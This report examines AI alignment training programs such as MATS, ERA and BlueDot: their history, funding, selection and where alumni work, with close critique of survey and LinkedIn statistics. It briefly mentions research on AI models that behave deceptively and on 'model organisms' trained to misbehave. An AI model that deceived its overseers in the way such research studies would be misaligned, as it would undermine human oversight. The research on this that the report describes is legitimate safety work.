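# AI alignment training programs and where their alumni work

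## What are the alignment training programs, and who runs them?

AI alignment training programs are short courses, fellowships and placements that prepare people to work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Nonprofits run most of them, and most date from 2021 or later. The largest research fellowship, MATS, had 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort. The jobs alumni take next are one way to tell whether the field is spreading into universities, AI companies and governments or mostly staffing the small organisations close to the programs.

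AI safety is technical research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, the hard case is a system that is more capable than its designers but must still robustly try to do what they intended. People in the field contrast safety work with capabilities work, which mainly aims to make AI more powerful.

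In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The network of nonprofits, funders, shared offices and online forums that grew around them is usually called the AI safety community. Much of it has roots in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour, and in LessWrong, a forum whose members were arguing about AI risk long before chatbots. The network includes 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and research groups such as Redwood Research and METR. Community organisations are employers founded within the network or funded mainly by its donors. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, are a different sort of employer, though many people move between the two.

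### How MATS grew

MATS began as a side project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration of faculty and students on global catastrophic risks that dates from May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. In late 2021, SERI's organisers tried out the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. As SERI MATS described it that December, they asked the discussion leaders of an online course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, interviewed the nominees, and paid them to study for ten hours a week over six weeks. The only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Each participant worked through Hubinger's reading list and rewrote an existing piece of alignment theory more clearly and fully. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research.

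About five people did, including Ryan Kidd, who was then a physics doctoral student and is now the chief executive. He told the story in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who both soon left, with founding MATS. He claims only to have scaled it and, with Christian Smith, to have "refounded" it as a separate charity.

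Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded SERI MATS from the start. It recommended $195,000 for the first two-month program and $1,008,127 for the second cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists connecting the scholars with alignment researchers in Berkeley as one purpose of the second grant. When recruiting for that cohort, SERI MATS listed several barriers to entering the field: a lack of contacts through whom to find mentors, a lack of peers, money worries and a low tolerance for risk. It proposed shared housing and offices as part of the solution.

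Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) counted 60 scholars and 15 mentors in the program's fourth round, in summer 2023. Until 2024, MATS was not a separate legal entity, and another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), held its funds. MATS then incorporated separately because, according to Kidd, it had outgrown that arrangement. MATS counted 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its summer 2025 cohort, and Kidd put the summer 2026 cohort at 120 fellows. In autumn 2026, MATS added a third yearly cohort, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

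MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Dropping "theory" from the name fits the program's move away from theory. In 2021 the organisers wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. In the cohort under way in January 2026, Kidd classed 27% of the work as evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), 26% as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), 18% as methods for overseeing and controlling AI systems, and about 10% as governance.

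### One participant's path

Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, began with a general form due by early September. It included written answers, two references and what MATS describes as a twenty-minute reasoning test. Applicants chose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who passed this stage applied to streams within a track, each led by one or more mentors with a common research agenda. Applicants to the empirical track first took standardised assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then read the remaining applications themselves and often added an interview or a work test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants for about ten hours of independent research. Finally, mentors ranked applicants, applicants ranked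 streams, and a matching procedure used both sets of rankings to produce a single offer for each successful applicant. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

MATS rejects most applicants. For the latest cohort at the time of the interview, Kidd put acceptance at 4 to 5% of those who filled in the first form, and at about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, gives roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, which implies a rate of between 5 and 6% for 120 places. Kidd had mentioned a rate of about 15% in an older, undated forum comment, so entry has very likely become harder, though it is unclear which applicants that figure counted. Formal credentials matter less than one might expect, since about a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, though about 15% already hold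 a doctorate. MATS does look for motivation to make a career in AI safety.

Fellows in the winter 2027 MATS cohort receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the twelve weeks, on top of housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. The computing budget is up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and $16,000 a month in technical ones. These terms have improved quickly since summer 2026, when MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, also for twelve weeks. Fellows have to justify what they spend on computing, and Kidd said most spent far less than the old limit. Fellows hold grants for independent research and are not employees.

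How fellows spend their time depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows with the Anthropic mentors hear a round of project pitches, take about a week to try some out, and receive an assignment in the second week. Those with the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, work in its offices. Every fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. A research manager on the MATS staff usually meets each fellow weekly too, and helps get stalled projects moving. The two milestones are a research plan partway through and a poster at a closing symposium, which people from the wider community attend. Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and there are parties, hikes and film nights. MATS (2026) counts the resulting social network among the benefits.

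After the twelve-week main program (ten weeks in autumn 2026), MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which currently pays $7,680 a month. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's milestones. It accepts about 80% of applicants, and about 75% of all fellows continue, so more than 90% must apply if both figures describe the same cohorts. A fellow may therefore live on MATS funding for well over a year, and a placement survey taken a few months after the main program will include many people who have not yet had to find a job.

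Fellows then look for jobs with a finished piece of research, a reference from a senior researcher and the credential of having been selected for the program. Kidd thinks employers particularly want the first two. MATS staff help with applications, but no job is guaranteed. Hiring managers tell Kidd that they have the money to hire but cannot find people who meet their bar, while many people retrain and never get hired. Kidd also cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, compared with 40 to 70% a year for applications to MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 54% of survey respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave further details, 64% had accepted an offer. Because this second group was smaller and self-selected, multiplying the two percentages would not give a placement rate.

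### The other programs

MATS trains only some of the field's fellows. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programs, that around 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 in other kinds of fellowship. That is more research fellows in one year than the "over a thousand" people who worked in the field full-time in 2025. Even if some people attend two programs, existing community organisations could hardly hire them all.

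The programs differ mainly in what they prepare people for.

| Prepares people for | Program | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| A first grounding | BlueDot Impact | Take online courses on AI safety and governance |
| Technical skills | ARENA | Learn the machine-learning engineering that safety research needs |
| Technical research | MATS | Research under a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, often with an extension |
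| Technical research | LASR Labs | Write a paper in a small supervised team in London |
| Technical research | SPAR | Research part time and remotely under a mentor |
| Technical research | AI Safety Camp | Join a part-time online team around a project leader |
| Technical research | Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) | Bring ideas from other disciplines to interpretability and the study of agency |
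| Policy research | GovAI | Research AI governance for about three months |
| Policy research | IAPS | Build practical policy skills for three months, in Washington or remotely |
| Policy research | ERA | Research governance or technical safety in Cambridge |
| Policy research | Pivotal | Research governance or technical safety in London |
| A placement | Talos | Train in European AI policy, then work at a host organisation |
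| A placement | Tarbell | Learn to report on AI, then work in a newsroom |
| A placement | Horizon | Prepare for and enter United States policy work |

The table's categories overlap. ERA and Pivotal are listed under policy, but Kidd recommends both to technical applicants who want experience before applying to MATS. Frontier labs also run fellowships, and Anthropic's is the best known.

BlueDot has reached by far the most people, more than 7,000, with a staff of seven. It grew out of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which also supplied the first MATS participants. It still prepares people for later programs, and MATS wants applicants to know about as much as a BlueDot course teaches. People often go through several programs in turn. Naci Cankaya, who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old organisation in the alignment community, had one mentor at SPAR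 and another at MATS. One of the research managers on MATS's staff page took a BlueDot course, then a bootcamp called ML4Good, then MATS. Each program can fairly list such a person among its alumni, so adding up the programs' success stories would count some people more than once.

### Who pays, and who mentors

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, is also the main funder of MATS. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which about $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving or from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that Coefficient Giving has long advised. Their direct share in 2024 was nearer two-thirds, but another $1.5 million came that year through BERI, the charity to which Open Philanthropy had made its early MATS grants. The other donors are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing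 Fund, another funder close to the AI safety community, gave $289,000 in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each donated between $35,000 and $120,000 worth of access to their models.

The same funder, Open Philanthropy, also supports many of the other programs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists a grant of £845,790 to ARENA. Open Philanthropy's grants page, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, lists funding for ML4Good and a European technology policy fellowship, and Kidd names Principles of Intelligence as another recipient. If this one grantmaker changed its mind, much of the training system would be affected at once. Expansion also depends on its funding. Kidd, raising money for the 2026 cohorts, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

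The mentors come from a wider range of organisations than the funding does. MATS says their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and RAND. Some mentors are academics, including Yoshua Bengio. MATS chooses mentors by polling a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations. Kidd says this committee has tended to give governance proposals low scores, which partly explains the technical slant. According to their MATS biographies, the autumn 2026 mentors include a group leader in protein chemistry at Oxford, a safety researcher at OpenAI, the chief executive of BlueDot and three people who work at Coefficient Giving, the main funder. One biosecurity mentor had already taught for SPAR and ERA.

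A mentor's employer matters to a fellow because the mentor writes the reference and often knows who is hiring. MATS says that people in its Anthropic stream often go on to work at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

### Where alumni can go

MATS lists three outcomes in its statement of purpose: working on AI safety at an existing organisation, founding a new one, and doing independent research. These categories are too coarse for the question of isolation, since "an existing organisation" might be Google or an eight-person nonprofit whose only donor also paid for the fellowship, so it is more useful to divide the destinations into six.

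Some alumni join frontier labs, either on a safety team or in capabilities work. Others go to universities, usually for a doctorate or a research post. Some enter government, including ministries, legislatures and the AI safety or security institutes (AISIs) that several states have set up, especially the British one. Others join or start community organisations. MATS alumni lead both Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, an interpretability group. Some become independent researchers and live on grants, typically short ones. These grants often come from Coefficient Giving or a similar fund, so these researchers still depend on the community financially. The rest leave AI safety for other work.

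The programs mostly advertise a single number, the retention rate, which is the share of alumni who work in AI safety at a later date. It counts the first five destinations equally, so a cohort that went entirely into government could have the same retention rate as one that went entirely into community organisations.

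## Where do MATS alumni work?

Most MATS alumni whose work MATS has recorded are still in AI safety. MATS reported a share of 78% in its 2024 survey, then 80% and later 75% in recruitment posts. It is much harder to tell how many work for labs, universities, governments or community organisations, because MATS usually publishes only the overall share. The percentages also cover different groups of alumni, whom MATS counted in different ways.

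### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It published the results that September in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

Thirty-five respondents (49%) described their current work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control", and another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups to get 56 people, or 78%. The other 16 chose neither description, and only one respondent (1.4%) reported capabilities work.

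People with very different employers could have chosen the first description. The replies MATS quotes include those of a first-year graduate student at Oxford who was continuing research begun at MATS, a doctoral student who had returned to Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, a researcher at MIRI, and a co-founder of a for-profit AI safety company. All four could fairly have said they were working on alignment, though only the MIRI researcher worked at an established community organisation. Another respondent, a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in spare time, probably falls outside the 78%.

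The survey does not show the total number of alumni who went to labs across all roles. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd explained that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and some had also chosen capabilities. Kidd added that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public, and that it would share the results.

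Alumni's work can be hard to classify from public information. One respondent was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to work with Evan Hubinger on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. This is clearly safety work, but the job title alone would not show it. Anyone classifying alumni from online profiles would have to find out or guess which team each person was on.

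Some of the 29% who worked independently seem to have liked it. One had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, especially those that built on other people's work. Others found it hard. One respondent, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful to continue. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Kidd has said that scholars ideally would not have to write competitive applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, so early in their research careers. He would like some of them to have one or two years of funding without a six-month grant deadline. At least some alumni did independent research to stay in the field while they looked for a job, so a retention rate that includes them is not an employment rate.

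Many respondents did not expect to stay where they were. MATS reports that many were pursuing academic careers or considering government and policy work, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. One respondent wanted to work on AI policy in the US government and was concentrating on gaining experience. Another was deciding whether to continue technical research or move into something less direct, such as grantmaking or helping run a program like MATS.

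### What the missing replies could change

If 72 replies were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and 85 of them did not answer. The 78% applies only to those who did. Let *r* be the share of the 85 non-respondents who were also working in AI safety. The retention rate for all alumni is then

(56 + 85*r*) / 157.

Retention would be 36% if none of the non-respondents had stayed in the field and 90% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

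| Share of non-respondents in AI safety | Retention rate for all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half the respondents' rate (39%) | 57% |
| The same as respondents (78%) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

A common concern is that people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, since they may have stopped reading the program's messages or feel they have nothing useful to report. The late replies are slight evidence of this, because people who reply late can be a rough guide to those who never reply. Two alumni who were doing capabilities work first completed the survey in September 2024, after MATS had finalized the data for its statistics. But two people are very few to go on, and several other alumni also answered late, for whom MATS did not publish a breakdown of their work. There could also be a bias the other way if alumni with demanding jobs at labs were too busy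 to answer.

The weaker conclusion that more than half of all alumni have stayed in AI safety is much safer. It holds if at least 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27%) stayed, so non-respondents would have to be very different from respondents for it to be false.

The survey also came early in many of these careers. The 60 scholars in the summer 2023 program, more than a third of the 157, had finished it less than a year before. Twenty-six people took part in the extension that followed, so some respondents had probably left MATS only a few months earlier. Their answers show what people do soon after a fellowship, when savings or a first grant may still support them, but not whether they will be in the field five years later.

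### After the spring 2024 extension

MATS followed a later group in more detail. These were the 36 scholars from the winter 2023–24 cohort who took part in an extension from April to July 2024. They were more highly selected than MATS scholars in general. Fifty had applied, and 72% got in. Each participant had a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that outside reviewers had approved, and independent funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

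About five months after the extension ended, MATS interviewed and surveyed 18 of the alumni. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and four more (22%) were doing some safety-related work. The counts below are calculated from the percentages MATS reports for their destinations.

| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
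| Established organisation | about 3 | about 17% |
| No job | 3 | 17% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| Co-founded a safety organisation | 1 | 6% |

The third row is somewhat uncertain. MATS reports 6% of the group at technical safety organisations in its summary, but later reports about 17% at established organisations. With the larger figure, the rows add up to exactly 18 people. Both figures could be right if some of the established organisations do not specialise in safety. One alumnus did join a frontier lab in a technical role unrelated to safety, though MATS may have counted that person under industry.

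By either figure, few of these alumni had an ordinary job at a safety organisation. Ten of the 18 were independent researchers or doctoral students. This fits the 2024 survey, in which more than a third of those still in the field had no employer. It suggests that the main obstacle for alumni in 2024 was finding a position rather than staying interested in the subject.

Near the end of the extension, sixteen scholars told MATS what they hoped to do next. About 43% named an existing safety organisation as their first choice, and about 56% named one as their second. When MATS compared these plans with outcomes, it found one person who had clearly got the safety job they wanted, two who had entered or continued a PhD as planned, and one who had founded an organisation as planned (Decode Research). It found no clear case of a scholar joining a frontier lab as planned, although several had tried.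 Most scholars had worried about their technical readiness, for instance because top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% raised visa or location problems, including the shortage of openings outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

MATS counted any paid position as employment, whether in a company, a university or another program, so the three people without jobs had none of these five months after the extension. It attributed such cases to weak backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry, and gaps in skill or experience. It also acknowledged that there were fewer safety positions than people who wanted them. MATS called the outcome a partial failure in how it prepared scholars to leave, and proposed regular career coaching and earlier attention to scholars at risk.

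The sample is so small that each person counts for almost six percentage points, and half of the group did not take part. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, between 31% and 81% of the whole group worked full time on AI safety, and between 8% and 58% had no job. Still, the 17% with no job is a useful warning. People in this group had passed a competitive selection and spent about half a year on supervised research, and most had published something, yet some could not find paid work.

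### The claim that 80% stay in the field

By autumn 2025, MATS was advertising for its ninth cohort with the claim that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The cut-off sensibly excluded the summer 2025 cohort, in which 75 of 98 fellows were continuing into a six-month extension.

MATS gave no sample size or method for the 80% figure. MATS may have traced individual alumni, as Kidd had described a year earlier. If so, survey non-response would matter less, and the main uncertainty would be how MATS decided what counted as working on safety or security. Safety or security work is also a broader category than the alignment and control work in the 2024 survey.

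If the 80% figure also held for the first four cohorts, about 126 of their 157 alumni would be in the field. The survey found 56 of them, so the other 70 would have to be among the 85 people who did not reply. That would be a rate of 82%, making non-respondents about as likely to stay in the field as respondents. This is possible, particularly if some of them entered the field after the survey or worked in security, but the rate is higher than one would normally expect from people who do not answer.

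The advertisement also mentioned more than 200 alumni at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". The list includes three frontier labs, a government institute, a large policy research organisation and three community organisations, but the advertisement gave only a single total, so these alumni could be mostly lab employees or mostly staff of small nonprofits.

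Even so, the total suggests that more alumni had found employers by 2025. Roughly 300 people had gone through MATS before that year: about 157 in the first four cohorts, at least 50 in winter 2023–24, and 90 in summer 2024 (Kidd's figure). Eighty percent of 300 is 240. If more than 200 of those worked at the listed employers or similar ones, at most about 40 were students, independent researchers or founders of very small organisations. In the 2024 survey, by contrast, 21 of the 56 people in the field were independent. The comparison is rough, since "and more" could cover almost any employer and some people attended more than one cohort. But one would hope to see alumni move from grants to salaries as they gained experience and the employers grew.

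MATS also said in the same post that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, such as Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. "Start-up" here includes research groups as well as companies with products. The percentage counts people, so two alumni who started one company together would both be included, and 10% of 300 alumni is about 30 founders. Alumni whose start-ups had closed would not be counted. Most founders are presumably also in the 80%, so adding the two percentages would count them twice.

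When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS left out the 2025 cut-off date and wrote that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". Read literally, this covers everyone who had ever finished the program, including people who had left a few months before. MATS was probably shortening its earlier claim rather than reporting a new count.

### The 2025 survey and its puzzling table

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The unsigned 2026 analysis of how MATS selects its fellows reports results for the 106 respondents who had taken part in the summer 2023 program or a later one, for whom MATS had application data. Someone at MATS or working for it appears to have written the analysis, because it refers in the first person to planning the autumn 2026 cohort and to outcomes that "we" cannot otherwise see.

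Respondents fall into groups according to the last MATS program they attended.

| Last program attended | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| Spring 2024 extension | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| Extension after summer 2024 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
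| Extension after winter 2024–25 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Summer 2025 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| Extension after summer 2025 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

That is about 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be counted in both groups. This overlap would mean that more than three quarters of respondents worked at frontier labs, which is very hard to believe, even though a person on Anthropic's safety team might reasonably count as both if the analyst treated Anthropic as a safety organisation.

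The last row is the clearest reason for doubt. The extension after summer 2025 had barely begun when MATS ran the survey, and its fellows were living on MATS grants, so it is very unlikely that all 18 who replied had jobs at frontier labs. They may have named their mentor's employer instead of their own, or the analyst may have misread a column of the data. The row for the spring 2024 extension is odd too. In December 2024, MATS had found only one of 18 respondents from that group at a frontier lab, yet all four who answered in 2025 are listed as working at one. All four could have changed jobs within a year, but given the other rows, an error in the categories seems more likely.

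The analyst counted blank answers as "no", which would lower the percentages, so missing answers do not explain the high numbers. The written conclusions do not explain them either, since they give the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, while every group in the table is at 83% or higher.

Even if the categories were sound, the sample would be biased in MATS's favour. According to the analysis, alumni chose whether to take part, and those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so 123 replies would be a response rate of roughly 27%, well below that of 2024. If 95% of all respondents worked at safety organisations, the share among all alumni could still be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all. Almost a third of the 106 were also from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension and had been alumni for a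 few weeks at most.

The column on funding received since MATS is easier to interpret. About 18 of the 20 respondents whose last program ended by July 2024 had received funding, compared with only about 16 of the 63 from the winter 2024–25 cohort onwards, including extensions. Older alumni have had more time to apply for grants, and blanks again count as "no", so the difference doesn't prove a trend. But it is consistent with the large share of independent researchers in 2024, and with the idea that grants supported many early alumni through their first years.

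### The 2026 figures, and where the records agree

In 2026, MATS lowered its headline figure and widened the group of alumni it covers. When it opened applications for winter 2027, MATS said that 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. After applications had closed, its website still gave 75%, and described the field as "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The share who had co-founded active start-ups was still 10%, and alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives in total. MATS again did not explain how it arrived at these figures.

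The share of alumni working in AI safety could have fallen from 80% to 75% without anyone leaving the field. MATS had counted 446 fellows when it recruited for summer 2026, which is probably close to the number who graduated before that year. Seventy-five percent of 446 is about 335 people, almost a hundred more than the roughly 240 implied by the earlier claim. If 80% of the older alumni still worked in the field, then about 65% of the 2025 graduates did. If 80% of the 2025 graduates also worked in the field, the rate among older alumni would have fallen to about 73%. The first explanation seems more likely, because recent graduates have had less time to find a position and faced more competition for each one.

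Excluding the 2025 survey, the records show 75% to 83% of alumni working in AI safety, counting people from the spring 2024 extension who did only some safety-related work. MATS collected all of these figures, and either respondents or MATS staff decided what counted as safety work, so the agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Still, most alumni very likely stay in the field for at least the first year or two. For the early cohorts, this would be false only if non-respondents differed extremely from respondents.

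Both records from 2024 also show that alumni often stayed in the field without having a job in it. Independent researchers made up 29% of respondents in the alumni survey and 33% in the extension follow-up.

There is far less data to compare on sectors. The 22% in PhD programs represents four people, and the 200 alumni at named employers are reported only as a total. For labs, the detailed 2024 follow-up and the 2025 table give nearly opposite results. MATS seems to have enough information for a better answer, since the analyst of the 2025 survey also had data on government and academic employers, but the table includes neither.

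## Where do alumni of the other programs work?

Alumni of the other programs seem to stay in AI safety about as often as MATS alumni do, and more than half of those who stay seem to work for nonprofits. Both findings come from one quick study of LinkedIn profiles, so they are rougher than the MATS figures. The programs' own reports add some detail, but they vary in rigor, from a survey of every participant to a list of employers in an advertisement.

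### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* analyses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had mentioned at least one of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, IAPS, Principles of Intelligence and Apart Labs, another research program. Clay wanted "late-stage" programs, meaning ones that could lead directly to a job, so the list excludes ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot. Some of the 647 were still doing a fellowship.

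Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and half of all alumni. The MATS numbers fit this estimate, since Clay found 218 MATS alumni at about the time MATS was claiming 446, or 49%. A reader who compared the two numbers suspected that many of the missing people had left AI safety for fields where fewer employers would recognise the fellowship's name. Others might have become senior enough in AI safety to delete it from their profiles and avoid unsolicited messages. The reader thought the first group was probably larger, in which case retention is lower than the LinkedIn profiles suggest.

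About 80% of the alumni in the sample were working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly during a summer project. He used AI tools to extract information from the profiles, then judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person's work counted. Clay calls the result directional, and someone else could easily get a different figure from the same profiles, particularly by classifying policy jobs differently when AI is only part of the work.

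The 80% matches what MATS reports for its own alumni, but this is weaker support than an independent figure would give, because a third of the profiles belonged to MATS fellows. When another reader was surprised by the high percentage, Clay agreed that it would be odd if every fellowship kept as many people as MATS. The rate among all alumni could also be very different, depending on what the people Clay didn't find are doing. If Clay found half of all alumni, the rate is between 40% and 90%. If Clay found a third, it is between 27% and 93%.

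Clay also found that most of the people working in AI safety were at nonprofits, but gave no exact share. This is the only estimate by sector that covers several programs. It doesn't show whether alumni stay inside the community, since RAND, many universities and small community organisations could all count as nonprofits.

Clay estimated that 4.5% of the sample, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab but weren't explicitly on a safety team. The total share at labs must therefore be higher. The share doing capabilities work could well be lower than 4.5%, because the 30 may include people in policy, security or operations.

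### Fellows who take another fellowship

The data on repeat fellowships are more reliable, because they depend on what people wrote on their profiles rather than on Clay's classification of their jobs. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after | Did another at any time |
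|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| Principles of Intelligence | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

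The rows add up to 665 profiles rather than 647, perhaps because some people attended two of the nine programs and are counted twice. The figures for the smallest programs mean little, since each IAPS fellow accounts for more than eight percentage points.

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. Clay concludes that ERA feeds other programs, and finds this surprising because ERA is about as competitive as most of them. MATS has the opposite pattern, with more than twice as many people doing another fellowship before it as after it. Clay attributes this to MATS's prestige.

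The MATS extensions probably explain part of the gap too, because a fellow who wants another half-year of funded research can get it without leaving MATS, whereas a fellow at a program with no extension has to apply elsewhere. On a LinkedIn profile, the main program and its extension would usually look like one long fellowship. Recent fellows have also had little time to start a second program, which lowers the "after" figure for any program that has grown as fast as MATS.

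Clay also counted how many people had gone directly from one program to another, in either direction. Among the technical programs, these moves centre on MATS, which shares 13 people with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. Among the policy programs, they centre on GovAI, which shares 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. Fewer people moved between technical and policy programs, though six moved between MATS and ERA and four between MATS and Talos. GovAI has about half as many profiles as MATS, so policy fellows seem to change programs more often. But people often leave less selective programs off their profiles, as Clay points out, so the true number who reached MATS through SPAR or AI Safety Camp is probably higher.

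The count of nine links between IAPS and GovAI is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that only four of the twelve IAPS fellows had done any other fellowship. Clay may have counted links from every profile that mentioned IAPS, including profiles of people who were in the sample only as GovAI alumni.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since all nine programs are supposed to lead to jobs. The shortage of places supports this view. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) puts Pivotal's acceptance rate at around 3%, so admitting someone who has already had similar training means turning away a newcomer.

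Several readers disagreed. One argued that a fellowship is really funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. Another had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared repeat fellowships to the several internships a student might do before graduating. This seems right, though incomplete. Two three-month fellowships take less time than MATS with its extension, and few people would call the extension a sign of failure.

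A third reader wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant. For them, a second fellowship would be more a stopgap than training, like the short grants some MATS alumni live on. We can't tell from Clay's figures which repeat fellowships were stopgaps, because they don't show what the 72 people did after their last fellowship. Repeat fellowships also affect the retention rate, since someone who goes straight from one program to another would very likely count as working in AI safety without having a job.

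### ERA's chosen examples

Many programs publish lists of successful alumni instead of statistics. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 fellows, with their employers. Here is how those 27 divide by type of employer.

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Community organisations | 16 | GovAI (4), Institute for Law & AI (2), and one each at Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Coefficient Giving, Conjecture, Constellation, Future of Life Institute, IAPS, MIRI, Rethink Priorities and Timaeus |
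| Government institutes | 4 | UK AI Security Institute (3), US AI Safety Institute (1) |
| General policy research organisations | 3 | RAND (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies (1) |
| Universities and academic institutes | 2 | Harvard, Mila |
| Other | 2 | Inference Magazine, Entrepreneur First |

Nobody on the list works at a frontier lab. Nearly 60% work for community organisations, including two that run their own fellowships and one that is the largest funder of such programs.

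These shares can't be generalised to all ERA alumni. ERA describes the 27 as alumni working to reduce risks from frontier AI at impactful organisations, which excludes anyone who left the field. It might also exclude someone at a lab whose work ERA did not regard as reducing risk. More than 170 fellows are not included. If just ten of them had joined labs, labs would be a more common destination than government institutes among the alumni whose employers are known.

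The list is also partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but Dennis has since moved to Microsoft to work on AI governance, according to a profile higher up on the same page. ERA also lists a Tom Reed at the UK AI Security Institute, while GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a Tom Reed among its new research scholars. If they are the same person, ERA's entry is probably old.

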